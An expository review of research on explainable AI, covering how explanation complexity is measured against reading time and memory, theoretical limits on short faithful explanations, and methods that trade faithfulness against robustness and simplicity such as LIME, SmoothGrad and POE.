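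We know more about which kinds of complexity matter than about how heavily an objective should penalise each one, so the seconds in the table are an unreliable guide to those penalties. Suppose a method has to choose between ten plain rules and an alternative with five rules and two newly defined concepts. The alternative is shorter, with seven lines. At the 2019 rates, it takes 17 or 18 seconds and the ten rules take 10 to 12. At the 2018 rates, the alternative is faster, by about 2 seconds for recipes and 7 for medicine. This is a rough calculation because it adds up figures from separate experiments.

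### Turning reading time into a score for graphs

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), measured reading time and used it to choose between explanations. Their models predict a number, such as the price of a house, by adding up a contribution from each feature. A bar chart of the weights can show a whole linear model. In a generalised additive model, each contribution can follow a curve, so the reader gets a separate graph for every feature. The curves usually predict better but give the reader more to read. COGAM shows some features as curves and others as bars, and leaves some out.

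To compare these mixtures, the team counted "visual chunks". Earlier research had found that people take longer to understand a graph line that changes direction more often. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, so it counts as three chunks. Straight lines and bars have their own weights, which the team estimated from reading times. They showed each of 305 people one of 27 versions of the house-price explanation, with 4, 8 or 12 features, and timed them as they studied it for a memory test. A straight-line graph had about 1.8 times the weight of one section of a curve, and a bar had about two-thirds the weight of a straight-line graph.

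The evidence for using the number of sections in a curve to measure reading difficulty is limited. In the fitted equation, each additional curved graph increased reading time, but each additional section slightly reduced it when the number of graphs stayed the same. Because the number of sections rose almost in step with the number of graphs, the team combined the two effects into a single increase in reading time per section. Their results showed only that more graphs take longer to read, and the equation left about two-thirds of the variation in reading time unexplained.

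The software trains each model by minimising prediction error plus a penalty on how sharply the curves bend. It repeats this for many combinations of curved, linear and omitted features to produce a large set of candidates. The team scores each candidate for accuracy and number of chunks after training, so the chunk count doesn't directly affect how the models are trained. A designer can then pick a candidate with the desired balance. On two of the four datasets, some candidates were about as accurate as the full set of curves and about as easy to read as the bar chart.

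In the main study, 1,858 people attempted the survey and 398 passed a test of reading graphs, though the three groups listed in the paper add up to only 381. Each person saw a bar chart, a full set of curves or a COGAM mixture for the same house-price data. They studied it and drew parts of it from memory. Then, with the explanation visible again, they used it to answer questions about how the price would change if a feature changed.

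People read the mixture about as quickly as the bar chart and remembered it about as well. The full set of curves took longer and was harder to remember. Yet the people with the curves gave the most accurate answers about price changes, followed by those with the mixture and then those with the bar chart. Some found it hard to do arithmetic with the bars, whereas they could read the answer off a curve. (On which explanation felt easiest, the paper contradicts itself.)

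The explanation with the highest cognitive load by COGAM's measure was the best to work from while it was on the screen. The measure was based on asking people to memorise explanations, and it predicted how hard each explanation was to memorise. A home buyer who wants to remember roughly what affects prices may be better off with the mixture, while a surveyor who has the graphs on the desk may prefer the curves.

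### Equal in size and unequal in difficulty

Some differences in difficulty have nothing to do with size. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied a problem in which a computer packs items of different sizes into bins so that as much as possible fits. Such a problem can have many equally good solutions. The team showed people two of these at a time and asked which was easier to understand. In the main experiment, 73 people made 1,668 choices.

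People tended to prefer solutions close to those produced by filling the largest bin first and always adding the largest item that fits. They also preferred bins with simple contents, such as a few items that filled the bin almost completely, and displays with the bins and items sorted by size. An increase of one standard deviation in a solution's complexity on one of these measures cut the odds that people would choose it by 21% to 31%. Disorder in the display had the largest effect.

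The two solutions in each pair used the same bins, had the same items available and packed the same total, so a user would lose nothing by getting the easier one. Similarly, if two explanations are equally faithful, any λ above zero selects the easier one. The size of λ matters only when the easier explanation is less faithful.

This study measured what people said was easier, not whether they understood it better. The three properties also explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices. Most people's choices were consistent with one another, so other causes could explain much of the rest. The solution to a packing problem also isn't an explanation of a model, so it's still a plausible guess that readers would prefer sorted feature lists, or rules that follow a familiar procedure.

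### Can people predict an algorithm too large to read?

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, challenge the use of size more directly. They argue that people can predict what an algorithm will do if it meets three conditions, however complicated it is inside:

- Available: the idea behind it comes easily to mind in that setting. When people see a ranked list of posts, they think of popularity before they think of commas.
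- Compact: its behaviour amounts to a single concept for the person. Likes, replies and views can merge into "engagement", but likes minus toxicity plus recency doesn't form a familiar whole.
- Aligned: the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. They may disagree about which posts are funny, for example.

To test this, the team assigned each of 1,250 people one of 25 algorithms that rank political posts from a social media feed. Without being given a description of the algorithm, people saw posts it had ranked near the top and near the bottom, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Five algorithms met all three conditions. Some were trivial, such as ranking by number of likes, while others used a large language model to rate how well written or how factual a post was. The other 20 failed at least one condition, though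 some were very simple, such as counting first-person pronouns.

People were right 85% of the time with the five algorithms and 54% of the time with the other 20. Guessing would give 50%. The least predictable of the five scored 79.6%, while the most predictable of the others scored 61.6%. Meeting one or two of the conditions gave no clear benefit.

Part of the theory is nearly true by definition, because someone who has the right concept in mind and applies it just as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. The experiment mainly shows when people can discover the concept for themselves. Of the 133 people whose description of their algorithm closely matched the real one, 125 had one of the five algorithms that met every condition. People whose description matched completely were right 97.5% of the time, so the concept was easy to use once they had found it.

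The result shows that the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to predict, since a language model with billions of them can follow a concept that people already know. It is much weaker evidence about the size of an explanation, because no participant was given one. A person who can't work out that a feed ranks posts by their commas would understand at once if someone told them. Likewise, "likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views" is nearly impossible to guess but fairly easy to apply with a calculator. Repeating the experiment with a one-sentence description of each algorithm would show how much of the difficulty remains.

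Compactness is a kind of size, counted in concepts the reader already has. Popowski and colleagues note that a physician may see one disorder where a layperson sees a cluster of symptoms, and they found no clear point at which an algorithm has too many parts to be compact. This suggests keeping size in the objective but counting it in these concepts, so that an explanation's size depends on who is reading it. Size would then be harder to calculate, because a designer would need to know which concepts the intended readers share. In the experiment, the researchers judged this themselves, sorting the algorithms by whether they met each condition.

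People sometimes predicted accurately without understanding the algorithm. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used likes, retweets and views, not length. Her rule worked because length correlated with those numbers in the posts she saw, so it might have failed with different posts.

A correct concept can also hide a feed's political leaning. When the language model ranked posts by writing quality, the order agreed with a ranking from most to least left-wing on 71% of the pairs that the team compared. Someone who was told that the feed rewarded good writing could predict it well without noticing that it tended to favour left-wing posts. Popowski and colleagues accept that people who need to find an algorithm's errors may have to know more about its inner workings.

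## Must an explanation short enough to read leave something out?

Most conceivable models have no complete explanation short enough to read, because there are far more models than short explanations. But the models people train are not arbitrary, so it is harder to say how much a short explanation of one of them must leave out.

### Counting models and explanations

A model that answers yes or no based on 20 yes-or-no features has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. If the answers follow no pattern, the only way to specify the model is to list them all, at one bit each. There are 2^1,048,576 possible models with these 20 features. Explanations 1,000 bits long can take only 2^1,000 forms, so they can single out at most one in every 2^1,047,576 of those models.

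*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives figures for relating these lengths to human reading and memory. At seven bits per character and 238 words per minute, 1,000 bits is a sentence of about 30 words, and a million bits takes a little over two hours to read. A person could therefore read the full list of answers but would remember almost none of it. The record for memorising the digits of pi, which also show no obvious pattern, is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

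Allowing an explanation to make some mistakes hardly helps at this length. For nearly all of these models, every 1,000-bit explanation is right on at most about 52% of inputs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Why trained models may need fewer bits

Almost none of those 2^1,048,576 models would be useful. A lender might, for example, add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total is above a threshold. With 20 yes-or-no features, fewer than 2^400 different models work this way, so 400 bits are enough to identify any of them exactly.

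Many models also change their output only gradually as the input changes. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, describes a simple way to approximate such a model by dividing the possible inputs into small boxes and recording one output for each. Halving the permitted error means halving the width of every box. With 10 features, this multiplies the number of boxes by 2^10, or 1,024, and with 1,000 features by 2^1,000.

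Real data usually fill very little of this space. Most combinations of pixel values, for example, look like static, not photographs. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows as it would with 10 features, because the empty boxes don't need to be described. The explanation is still too long to read, since ten slices along each of 10 dimensions make 10 billion boxes. An explanation that has to hold only near one input can be much shorter, which is one reason methods such as LIME explain a single prediction at a time.

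### Kolmogorov complexity and rate-distortion theory

The length of an explanation depends partly on how well someone wrote it. To find out what even the best writer would have to include, theorists use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Suzuki and Wang's example is the string "01" repeated a million times. It has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. A typical string of two million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself.

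Switching programming languages changes the complexity by no more than the length of a translator between them, because a program in one language will run in another if we put the translator in front of it.

For a model f, the complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model, and proves that a perfect one needs K(f) bits. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a perfect explanation in this sense is a program for f. The result is still useful because it sets the limit at K(f) rather than the number of parameters, and a network with billions of parameters might compute something simple. No general method can calculate K(f). Finding a program for f shows that K(f) is no higher than that program's length, but a shorter one may exist.

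Rao also proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input. How much this matters depends on the input. Suppose a lending model follows a simple rule with a single exception among 1,048,576 possible applicants. Identifying the exception takes 20 bits, and an explanation that omits it is wrong for only that applicant. Most readers could ignore the error, but an investigator looking for a rule that someone had planted to favour a friend could not.

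Rate-distortion theory deals with the size of the error. Claude Shannon developed it to study lossy compression, where a shorter message is allowed to be less exact, as in a compressed photograph. Distortion is the harm done by replacing the original with the compressed version, and someone must first choose how to measure it. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) defines the rate-distortion function R(δ) as the smallest average number of bits that keeps the expected distortion at δ or below.

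For the arbitrary yes-or-no model, we can work this function out. If δ is the share of inputs that the explanation gets wrong, the number of bits is approximately

> 2^20 × (1 + δ log₂ δ + (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ))

| Share of inputs wrong | Bits needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 964,000 |
| 10% | 557,000 |
| 25% | 198,000 |
| 40% | 30,000 |
| 48% | 1,200 |
| 50% | 0 |

On every such curve, the more accurate the explanation already is, the more bits it takes to remove another percentage point of error. Similarly, in the earlier four-term model, the first term removed 16 units of error and the last removed only 0.25.

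In Rao's version for explanations, the shortest explanation with error at most δ needs at least R(δ) bits, up to a constant. The proof is short because Rao defines R(δ) as the number of bits needed to represent the model with that much error, and an explanation is one such representation. Shannon's theory, by contrast, averages over many messages that a sender might send. To calculate the bound for a particular neural network, someone would have to specify which other models the explanation must distinguish it from, since a reader who already knows which model it is needs no bits.

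Another of Rao's results can't be right as stated. Rao claims that any explanation of an arbitrary yes-or-no model is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs unless it is nearly as long as the full list of answers. But an explanation that listed the answers for three-quarters of the inputs and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of them all.

### Four conditions that conflict

These results compare an explanation with a model and don't consider whether the model is any good. Suzuki and Wang add the model's performance and the difficulty of its task. They prove that, for any model with a completely faithful explanation,

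> expected log perplexity + expected length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the correct output

up to a constant and a term that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length. All the quantities are in bits.

Log perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the correct output. It is 3 bits if the model gives that output a probability of 1/8, and 0 if the model is certain of it. The right-hand side is a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output when given the input. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

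The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. A standard coding method uses the probabilities from the explanation to give every output its own codeword, with about 3 bits for an output with probability 1/8 and about 10 bits for one with probability 1/1,024. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to recover the correct output, so they form a program for it, and their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

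Suppose a model's task is always to recite the same 1,000 random digits, which carry about 3,320 bits. If it recites them perfectly, its log perplexity is 0, and a completely faithful explanation needs about 3,320 bits, since it must contain the digits in some form. A worse model might have memorised only the first 600 digits and give all ten possible digits equal probability at each of the other 400 positions. Its explanation can be about 1,330 bits shorter, but its log perplexity is higher by the same amount.

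It follows that four conditions can't all hold at once: a complex task, a model that performs it well, an explanation short enough to read, and complete faithfulness. Any three are possible:

- If the task is simple, a good model can have a short and complete explanation. A model that copies its input to its output is an extreme case.
- If poorer performance is acceptable, developers can replace the model with a simpler one that people can read.
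- If nobody has to read the explanation, the model's own code and weights are completely faithful. For a model with seven billion parameters of eight bits each, they come to 56 billion bits, or about 14 years of reading day and night.
- If the explanation may be incomplete, it can be short even when the task is complex and the model good.

Suzuki and Wang recommend the last of these for most applications, because developers usually can't simplify the task and won't accept a worse model. They want researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and they think regulators should assume that explanations will be incomplete.

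Rao similarly concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error all at once. The argument depends on how much error counts as negligible, since the proof guarantees a mistake on only one input. Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may be impossible to satisfy because it requires that users be able to interpret the output of accurate high-risk systems. That would be true only if interpreting an output meant having a complete account of the model, and the credit rules described earlier require much less than that.

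### How far the four-way result reaches

Suzuki and Wang's inequality is weaker than their summary suggests, because it covers one output at a time. A program can always produce an output by printing it, so the output's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant. The bound therefore requires an explanation of almost no length for a yes-or-no loan decision. For a 500-word chatbot answer, it can't require an explanation much longer than 500 words, which most people could read.

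The case against complete explanations is much stronger for a whole model than for a single answer, because we can treat the model's answers to many inputs as one long output. The full list of answers from the arbitrary yes-or-no model is 1,048,576 bits long. By the counting argument, a model that gets them all right needs an explanation of about that length.

The inequality also depends on why the correct output is complex. Suppose the task is to produce 1,000 fresh random digits each time, instead of reciting the same ones. Each output is just as complex as before, but "choose every digit at random" is now a short and complete explanation of a model that performs as well as any model can. Even the best possible model has a log perplexity of about 3,320 bits here, which is enough to satisfy the inequality however short the explanation is. So the bound requires a long explanation only where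 the right output is hard to compute but a good model can largely predict it. Suzuki and Wang suspect that language tasks are like this, since text generators were poor before large models, but they say nobody can confirm it by calculation.

Another limitation is the constant, which includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation. This program stands for everything the reader knew beforehand. If it already contained the weights of ten well-known models, "it is number three" would be a completely faithful explanation. The inequality would still hold, but the constant would be hundreds of billions of bits, making the bound meaningless. Human readers also know a great deal beforehand, which is why people in the feed-ranking experiment could predict a huge language model once they guessed that it rewarded good writing. In effect, the theorem limits the explanation and the reader's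 knowledge together, and nobody knows how to measure that knowledge in bits.

A short explanation isn't always easy to use, either. "Choose a move that leads to the best result you can force" is a complete description of a perfect chess player, and together with the rules of chess it fits on a few pages. No person could use it to predict the next move in a difficult position, because the calculation is far too long. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, a gap that Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. Rao goes too far in equating Kolmogorov complexity with the minimum mental resources needed to understand a function. Compression can also make reading harder. In the experiments on imaginary aliens, people were slower when a short name replaced a phrase they could have read in full.

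The four-way result applies only to complete faithfulness, as Suzuki and Wang say, and they derive no limit for explanations that are merely good. An explanation can be incomplete without containing anything false. "You would have got the loan if your income had been €200 higher" may be exactly true, though it doesn't describe how the model treats anyone else. In Rao's framework an explanation must give an output for every input, so saying nothing about the other applicants counts as error. LIME's short list of words described very little of the newsgroup classifier, but it was enough to show that "Posting" influenced the result.

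### Measuring a reader's share of the bits

Kolmogorov complexity can't be calculated, so anyone who wants to design explanations needs a more practical way of counting bits. The information bottleneck provides one. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used it to explain reward functions, which specify how much an artificial agent gains in each situation. The method looks for the explanation Z that maximises

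> I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

Here X is the situation, Y is the reward, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. I(Y; Z) measures how much the explanation Z reveals about the reward, and I(X; Z) measures its complexity as the amount of detail it keeps about the situation. The weight β has the same role as λ in the earlier objective. At β = 1 or above, it is best to explain nothing, because an explanation can't reveal more bits about the reward than it keeps about the situation.

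For example, a grid might have 25 equally likely squares, each with its own reward. An explanation that distinguishes every square keeps log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, and one that puts them all together keeps none. One that sorts them into five equal groups keeps 2.3 bits, whether each group contains squares with similar rewards or is just a column of the grid. But the columns may be almost useless for predicting the reward.

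Bits may not measure human effort. Miller concluded that the number of chunks, not bits, limits what people can hold in immediate memory. However, Arumugam and colleagues survey a large body of work that models a human decision-maker as a channel that can carry only so many bits from the situation to the action. Sanneman and colleagues also cite evidence that colour words in many languages come close to the best possible balance between precision and complexity.

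They tested the idea in two online experiments, keeping the answers of 45 people in each. In the first, people saw a heat map of a five-by-five grid of rewards, with the squares merged into one to eight regions. The rewards either fell away smoothly from a peak or were random. In the second, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained, and the heat map showed regions of a colour chart. Some maps grouped squares or colours by reward, while others grouped them by something less relevant, such as a square's column or a colour's redness. This let the team vary how well a map predicted the reward without changing its complexity.

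Distortion was the average squared error of the best prediction someone could make from the map. People reported their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. To measure understanding, the team asked people to rank features by their importance to the reward and to choose a route through a grid that would collect as much reward as possible.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two quantities always rise together and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

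| Experiment | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and choice of route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | weak (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | weak (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

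In every version, people ranked features less accurately as distortion rose. When the team analysed each version separately, the link between complexity and workload was significant only for the random grid. When they combined the two versions in each experiment and allowed for some people reporting more effort than others, the link was significant in both experiments.

The route measure failed in the colour experiment, even in the combined analysis. Sanneman and colleagues point out that some people found the best route by guessing, although their map contained no useful information. The display probably mattered too, because the heat map in the grid experiment covered the same squares that people had to cross, while in the colour experiment they had to look up each colour on a separate chart and then plan a route. Cognitive load theory attributes this kind of load to presentation, and the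 number of bits in the explanation doesn't measure it.

The strong results for feature ranking may partly reflect the task itself, since people could get much of the answer by reading the map. The workload results are less open to this objection, but they don't show that bits are a better measure than a simple count of regions, because maps with more bits generally had more regions and the team didn't test which predicted effort better.

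They suggest that a designer could set an acceptable workload, find the matching complexity, and then minimise distortion at that level. The complexity limit would then be based on measurement. But correlations were about 0.2 in three of the four versions, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how hard a particular person will find a particular map.

### Do larger formulas need more explaining?

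If complex models need longer explanations, larger models should need longer explanations than smaller ones. *Evolving Explanations* tested this on formulas that its search program had fitted to data. One copy of a language model, Llama 3 8B, described each formula in words. Another copy tried to reconstruct the formula from the description, and a program compared the two formulas on 200 inputs. If they differed too much, the first copy tried again at a higher level of detail, on a five-level scale from the overall trend to a full account of every term.

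The method succeeded in 84% of 250 runs. Of the successful runs, 63% stopped at the second level, which requires only the terms and the direction of their effects. The number of symbols in a formula only weakly predicted the level of detail it needed (correlation 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

This is some evidence against using size as a stand-in for how much explaining a model needs, but no person read any of the explanations, and the experiment could easily have missed a stronger link. The formulas had only 3 to 17 symbols, so all were short enough to quote in full. On four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas, which suggests that much of the variation came from the language model's randomness. The levels also measure how much detail the prompt asked for, not the length of the response.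 A list of terms and directions wouldn't normally be enough to recover a formula's coefficients, so the model probably often wrote more than the prompt required.

One dataset in the study shows that a formula can have a small error and still leave out much of what produced the data. The researchers generated the dataset from a formula with four variables, a square root and a fraction. The search program, which favours short formulas, always returned the product of two of the variables, which accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the data. The language model described that product faithfully every time, so readers would not learn that the other two variables were involved.

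## How can faithfulness be traded against simplicity and stability?

A method needs a formula for faithfulness before it can trade faithfulness against anything else, and two sensible formulas can disagree about which explanation is faithful. The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) shows how large the disagreement can be. Its graph is a straight line of slope 1 with small, rapid ripples. Suppose the explanation is a single number that tells a reader how steeply f rises at x = 0.

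One formula compares this number with the gradient, the function's exact slope at that point. Here the gradient is 1 + 5 cos(50x), or 6 at x = 0. Another formula uses the number as the slope of a straight line and compares that line with the function over a whole neighbourhood. Between −1 and 1, the ripples largely cancel out, so the best slope is about 1.

| Slope in the explanation | Squared error against the gradient | Mean squared error against the function from −1 to 1 |
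|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.005 |

A slope of 6 is useful for small changes in x, and a slope of 1 for larger ones. If x rises to 0.01, the output rises to 0.058, where a slope of 6 predicts 0.06 and a slope of 1 predicts 0.01. If x rises to 1, the output is 0.97, where a slope of 6 predicts 6 and a slope of 1 predicts 1.

### Twenty-three formulas for one property

Subhash and colleagues' survey gives 23 formulas for faithfulness, not counting several that apply only to images. Some compare the model's predictions with those a reader would get from the explanation. Most of the formulas for feature attributions change the input and record what happens to the output. They differ in whether they change the features that the explanation marks as important or all the others, and in what they put in place of a removed feature. Some require the attributions to equal the changes in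 output, while others only require them to be in the right order.

The choice of faithfulness measure can reverse the verdict on an explanation. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a high income or large savings. An applicant has both, but the explanation for her approval names only her income. One measure, sufficiency, keeps the named feature and removes the rest. The model still approves her, so the explanation gets the highest score. Another measure, comprehensiveness, removes the named feature and keeps the rest. The model still approves her because of her savings, so the same explanation gets the lowest score.

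*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that these two measures and a version of the neighbourhood formula above can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. It argues that none of them is correct for every purpose. A bare list of features can mean either that those features were enough for the decision or that the decision depended on them, and which meaning applies depends only on how the explanation is used.

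A method can also imply a measure of faithfulness that its designers never stated. The same paper examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in credit letters. The procedure compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile, switches groups of features from one to the other in every possible order, and reports the groups with the largest average effect. The paper shows that this ranks letters of equal length exactly as one correlation measure of faithfulness would. In choosing this procedure, the researchers therefore also chose that measure and its comparison to a single approved profile.

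### Which properties conflict?

Besides faithfulness, complexity and robustness, Subhash and colleagues discuss homogeneity, meaning whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. Raising faithfulness for the worst-served group can lower average faithfulness. Faithfulness also conflicts with robustness when the model's behaviour changes sharply between similar inputs, because a faithful explanation has to change too.

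For image models, researchers have found a conflict between making explanations look clean and making them faithful. Some methods produce uncluttered pictures that barely change when researchers retrain the model on shuffled labels. These pictures may be easy to read, but they reveal little about what the model learned.

Effective complexity combines faithfulness and complexity in one measure, the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance. With the squared errors of the earlier four-term model, a tolerance of 2 gives an effective complexity of two features, and a tolerance of 1 gives three. The tolerance replaces λ and may be easier to choose, since an engineer who can't put a number on a reader's attention may still know how much error is acceptable.

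Stability is easy to achieve by itself. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that the most stable explanation is one that never changes, whatever the input. But greater stability doesn't always reduce faithfulness. According to Subhash and colleagues, the same paper proved that smoothing an explanation makes it more faithful under certain assumptions, while other researchers found that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness.

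The rippled function shows how both can be true. Its gradient falls from 6 to −4 between x = 0 and x = 0.063. An explanation that gives a slope of 1 everywhere is perfectly stable, and it is more faithful than the gradient by the neighbourhood formula but less faithful by the gradient formula. Whether stability requires giving up any faithfulness therefore depends on the formula, so one has to choose the formula before deciding how much to give up.

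### How LIME and SmoothGrad set the balance

Most methods have no setting for this balance, but their design still determines it. SmoothGrad, a popular method for images, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's gradients at the resulting points. Its main setting, δ, controls how far the points spread. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs at nearby points, and it also needs a neighbourhood size. Subhash and colleagues note that LIME's explanations are optimal under the neighbourhood formula for faithfulness, so tests that use it will favour LIME.

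For the rippled function at x = 0, SmoothGrad gives 1 + 5e^(−1250δ²) on average. This is about 5.4 at δ = 0.01, 4.0 at δ = 0.02, 1.2 at δ = 0.05 and 1.0 at δ = 0.1. LIME fits a line with the same slope at each δ if it draws its points from the same distribution, weights them equally and has no limit on features. Changing δ from 0.01 to 0.05, which looks like a technical adjustment, therefore moves the user from one notion of faithfulness almost to the other.

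Changing δ may not even improve stability. Tadesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on simple functions and measured robustness by the squared differences between explanations for different inputs. For a sum of cubes, a larger δ made the explanations less faithful and no more robust. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over the noise gives 3x² + 3δ². Increasing δ therefore raises every explanation by the same amount, which increases the error but leaves the differences between explanations unchanged.

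For a sum of exponentials, more smoothing can make explanations both less faithful and less robust. Averaging e^x over the noise multiplies it by e^(δ²/2). At δ = 1, this makes each explanation about 65% too large and increases the differences between explanations by the same percentage. For a sum of sines, averaging shrinks the gradients, which makes explanations more robust but less faithful. The user would therefore need to know the shape of the function to predict the effect of smoothing.

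### Choosing the balance directly

Tadesse and colleagues instead optimise the weighted sum of properties described earlier. Their method is called Property Optimised Explanations, or POE, and it measures each property by a loss, where lower is better. The main losses are:

- Faithfulness: the squared distance between the explanation and the model's gradient.
- Robustness: the squared differences between explanations of different inputs, with more weight on pairs of similar inputs.
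- Smoothness: the squared differences between the scores of related features in one explanation, such as neighbouring pixels.
- Complexity: the sum of the absolute values of the scores.

Robustness and smoothness are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. An image explanation is robust but not smooth if it shows the same speckled pattern for every similar photograph.

A case with two similar inputs and one feature is small enough to solve by hand. The gradient is 3 at one input and 1 at the other. If the explanations are a and b, the method minimises

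> (a − 3)² + (b − 1)² + λ(a − b)²

The solution always keeps the average at 2 and shrinks the difference between a and b from 2 to 2/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | Explanations | Faithfulness loss | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 and 1.8 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| very large | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first 0.5 of faithfulness loss removes three-quarters of the squared difference between the two explanations. Going from λ = 2 to complete agreement adds another 0.72 of loss but reduces the squared difference by only 0.16. Both inputs then have the same explanation, which is wrong by 1 for each.

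The complexity loss works differently. Take a single input whose two features have gradients 3 and 1, and add a penalty of 2 for each unit of absolute value. The method now minimises

> (u − 3)² + (v − 1)² + 2(|u| + |v|)

The answer is u = 2 and v = 0. The penalty removes the weaker feature, as intended, but it also reduces the stronger one from 3 to 2. A reader would be right about which feature matters more but would underestimate its effect by a third. An explanation of 3 and 0 is just as short and has half the squared error.

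Tadesse and colleagues penalise the absolute values of the weights because counting the features directly makes the optimisation much harder. A common way to remove the penalty's effect on the weights is to use it only to choose the features, then estimate the weights again without it. LIME does this for text. POE could do the same, though the result would no longer minimise its stated objective.

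### Explaining a known set of inputs, or one at a time

If the user knows all the inputs in advance, POE can solve for every explanation together. With squared losses, the problem is a quadratic program, which software can solve exactly. This setting also allows other definitions of the properties. For example, robustness can depend on the largest difference between explanations instead of the average, and faithfulness can mean matching the model's output instead of its gradient.

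The output-matching formula is weak by itself because it checks each explanation only at the input being explained. It multiplies each feature's score by the feature's value, adds up the results and compares the total with the output. If an input has two features, both equal to 1, and the output is 4, scores of 3 and 1 match perfectly, but so do 1 and 3, or 100 and −96. The objective needs other terms to distinguish between these explanations.

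The problem is harder when requests arrive one at a time, as when customers ask about decisions. A robust explanation for one input has to resemble the explanations for nearby inputs, including ones nobody has asked about yet. Those explanations also have to be faithful and robust, so the method has to consider all possible inputs together.

Tadesse and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model for estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The process starts with a prior, the assumption that the function has similar values at similar inputs, so a measurement at one input also changes the estimates at nearby inputs. In POE, the unknown function is the explanation, and the gradients of the machine-learning model are the noisy measurements. Fitting the measurements corresponds to faithfulness, and the prior corresponds to robustness and smoothness.

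They prove that the most probable explanation under this model approaches the one that minimises the weighted sum as the number of measured inputs grows and the prior becomes vague about the explanations' overall level. This is another example of the equivalence between penalties and priors described earlier. The method measures gradients at a limited set of reference inputs and combines them to answer each new request. As they added reference inputs, the total loss quickly approached that of the exact solution for a known set of inputs. They also tested the method on ResNet-50, a large image classifier, with up to 1,000 reference images.

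### How well does explicit optimisation work?

In their main experiments, Tadesse and colleagues compare POE with LIME, SmoothGrad and two methods that also consider several properties. They judge the methods against the Pareto front, the set of explanations for which improving one property means worsening another. On most of the simple functions they tried, only POE covered the whole front. Some settings of LIME and SmoothGrad gave explanations that were both less faithful and less robust than the alternatives.

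Another method, AGG, finds the best weighted average of several existing methods' attributions for each prediction. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) introduce it in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They prove that the loss of a weighted average equals the average loss of the attributions in it minus a term for how much those attributions disagree. For example, if the true gradient is 2 and two methods give 3 and 1, each has a squared error of 1. The disagreement term is also 1, so an equally weighted average has no error.

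Decker and colleagues optimised AGG's explanations of the image network VGG16 for robustness. Small changes to the input then changed the explanations by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.99 for plain gradients and 0.52 for the most stable single method. When they optimised for faithfulness instead, AGG's figure rose to 0.64.

AGG can also minimise a weighted sum of several properties, as POE does, but it can only mix the explanations it is given. If the true gradient is 4 and the available methods give 3 and 1, the closest mixture is 3. Tadesse and colleagues found this limitation when they built AGG from three LIME and three SmoothGrad explanations. A better or more varied set might have improved the results.

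The other method, MOFAE, comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) and doesn't require weights. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to produce a collection of explanations with different balances of faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity. Wang and colleagues report better results on all three than six other methods on eight datasets. Tadesse and colleagues found that MOFAE sometimes missed large parts of the front, and that a user couldn't direct it to a particular balance. It may still suit someone who doesn't know what weights to choose and would rather look at the options.

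POE had a large advantage in this comparison, because Tadesse and colleagues scored every method on the losses that POE minimises. When POE finds the exact minimum, no other method can get a lower weighted sum of those losses. The results still show that the other methods often score much worse than the best possible on these measures.

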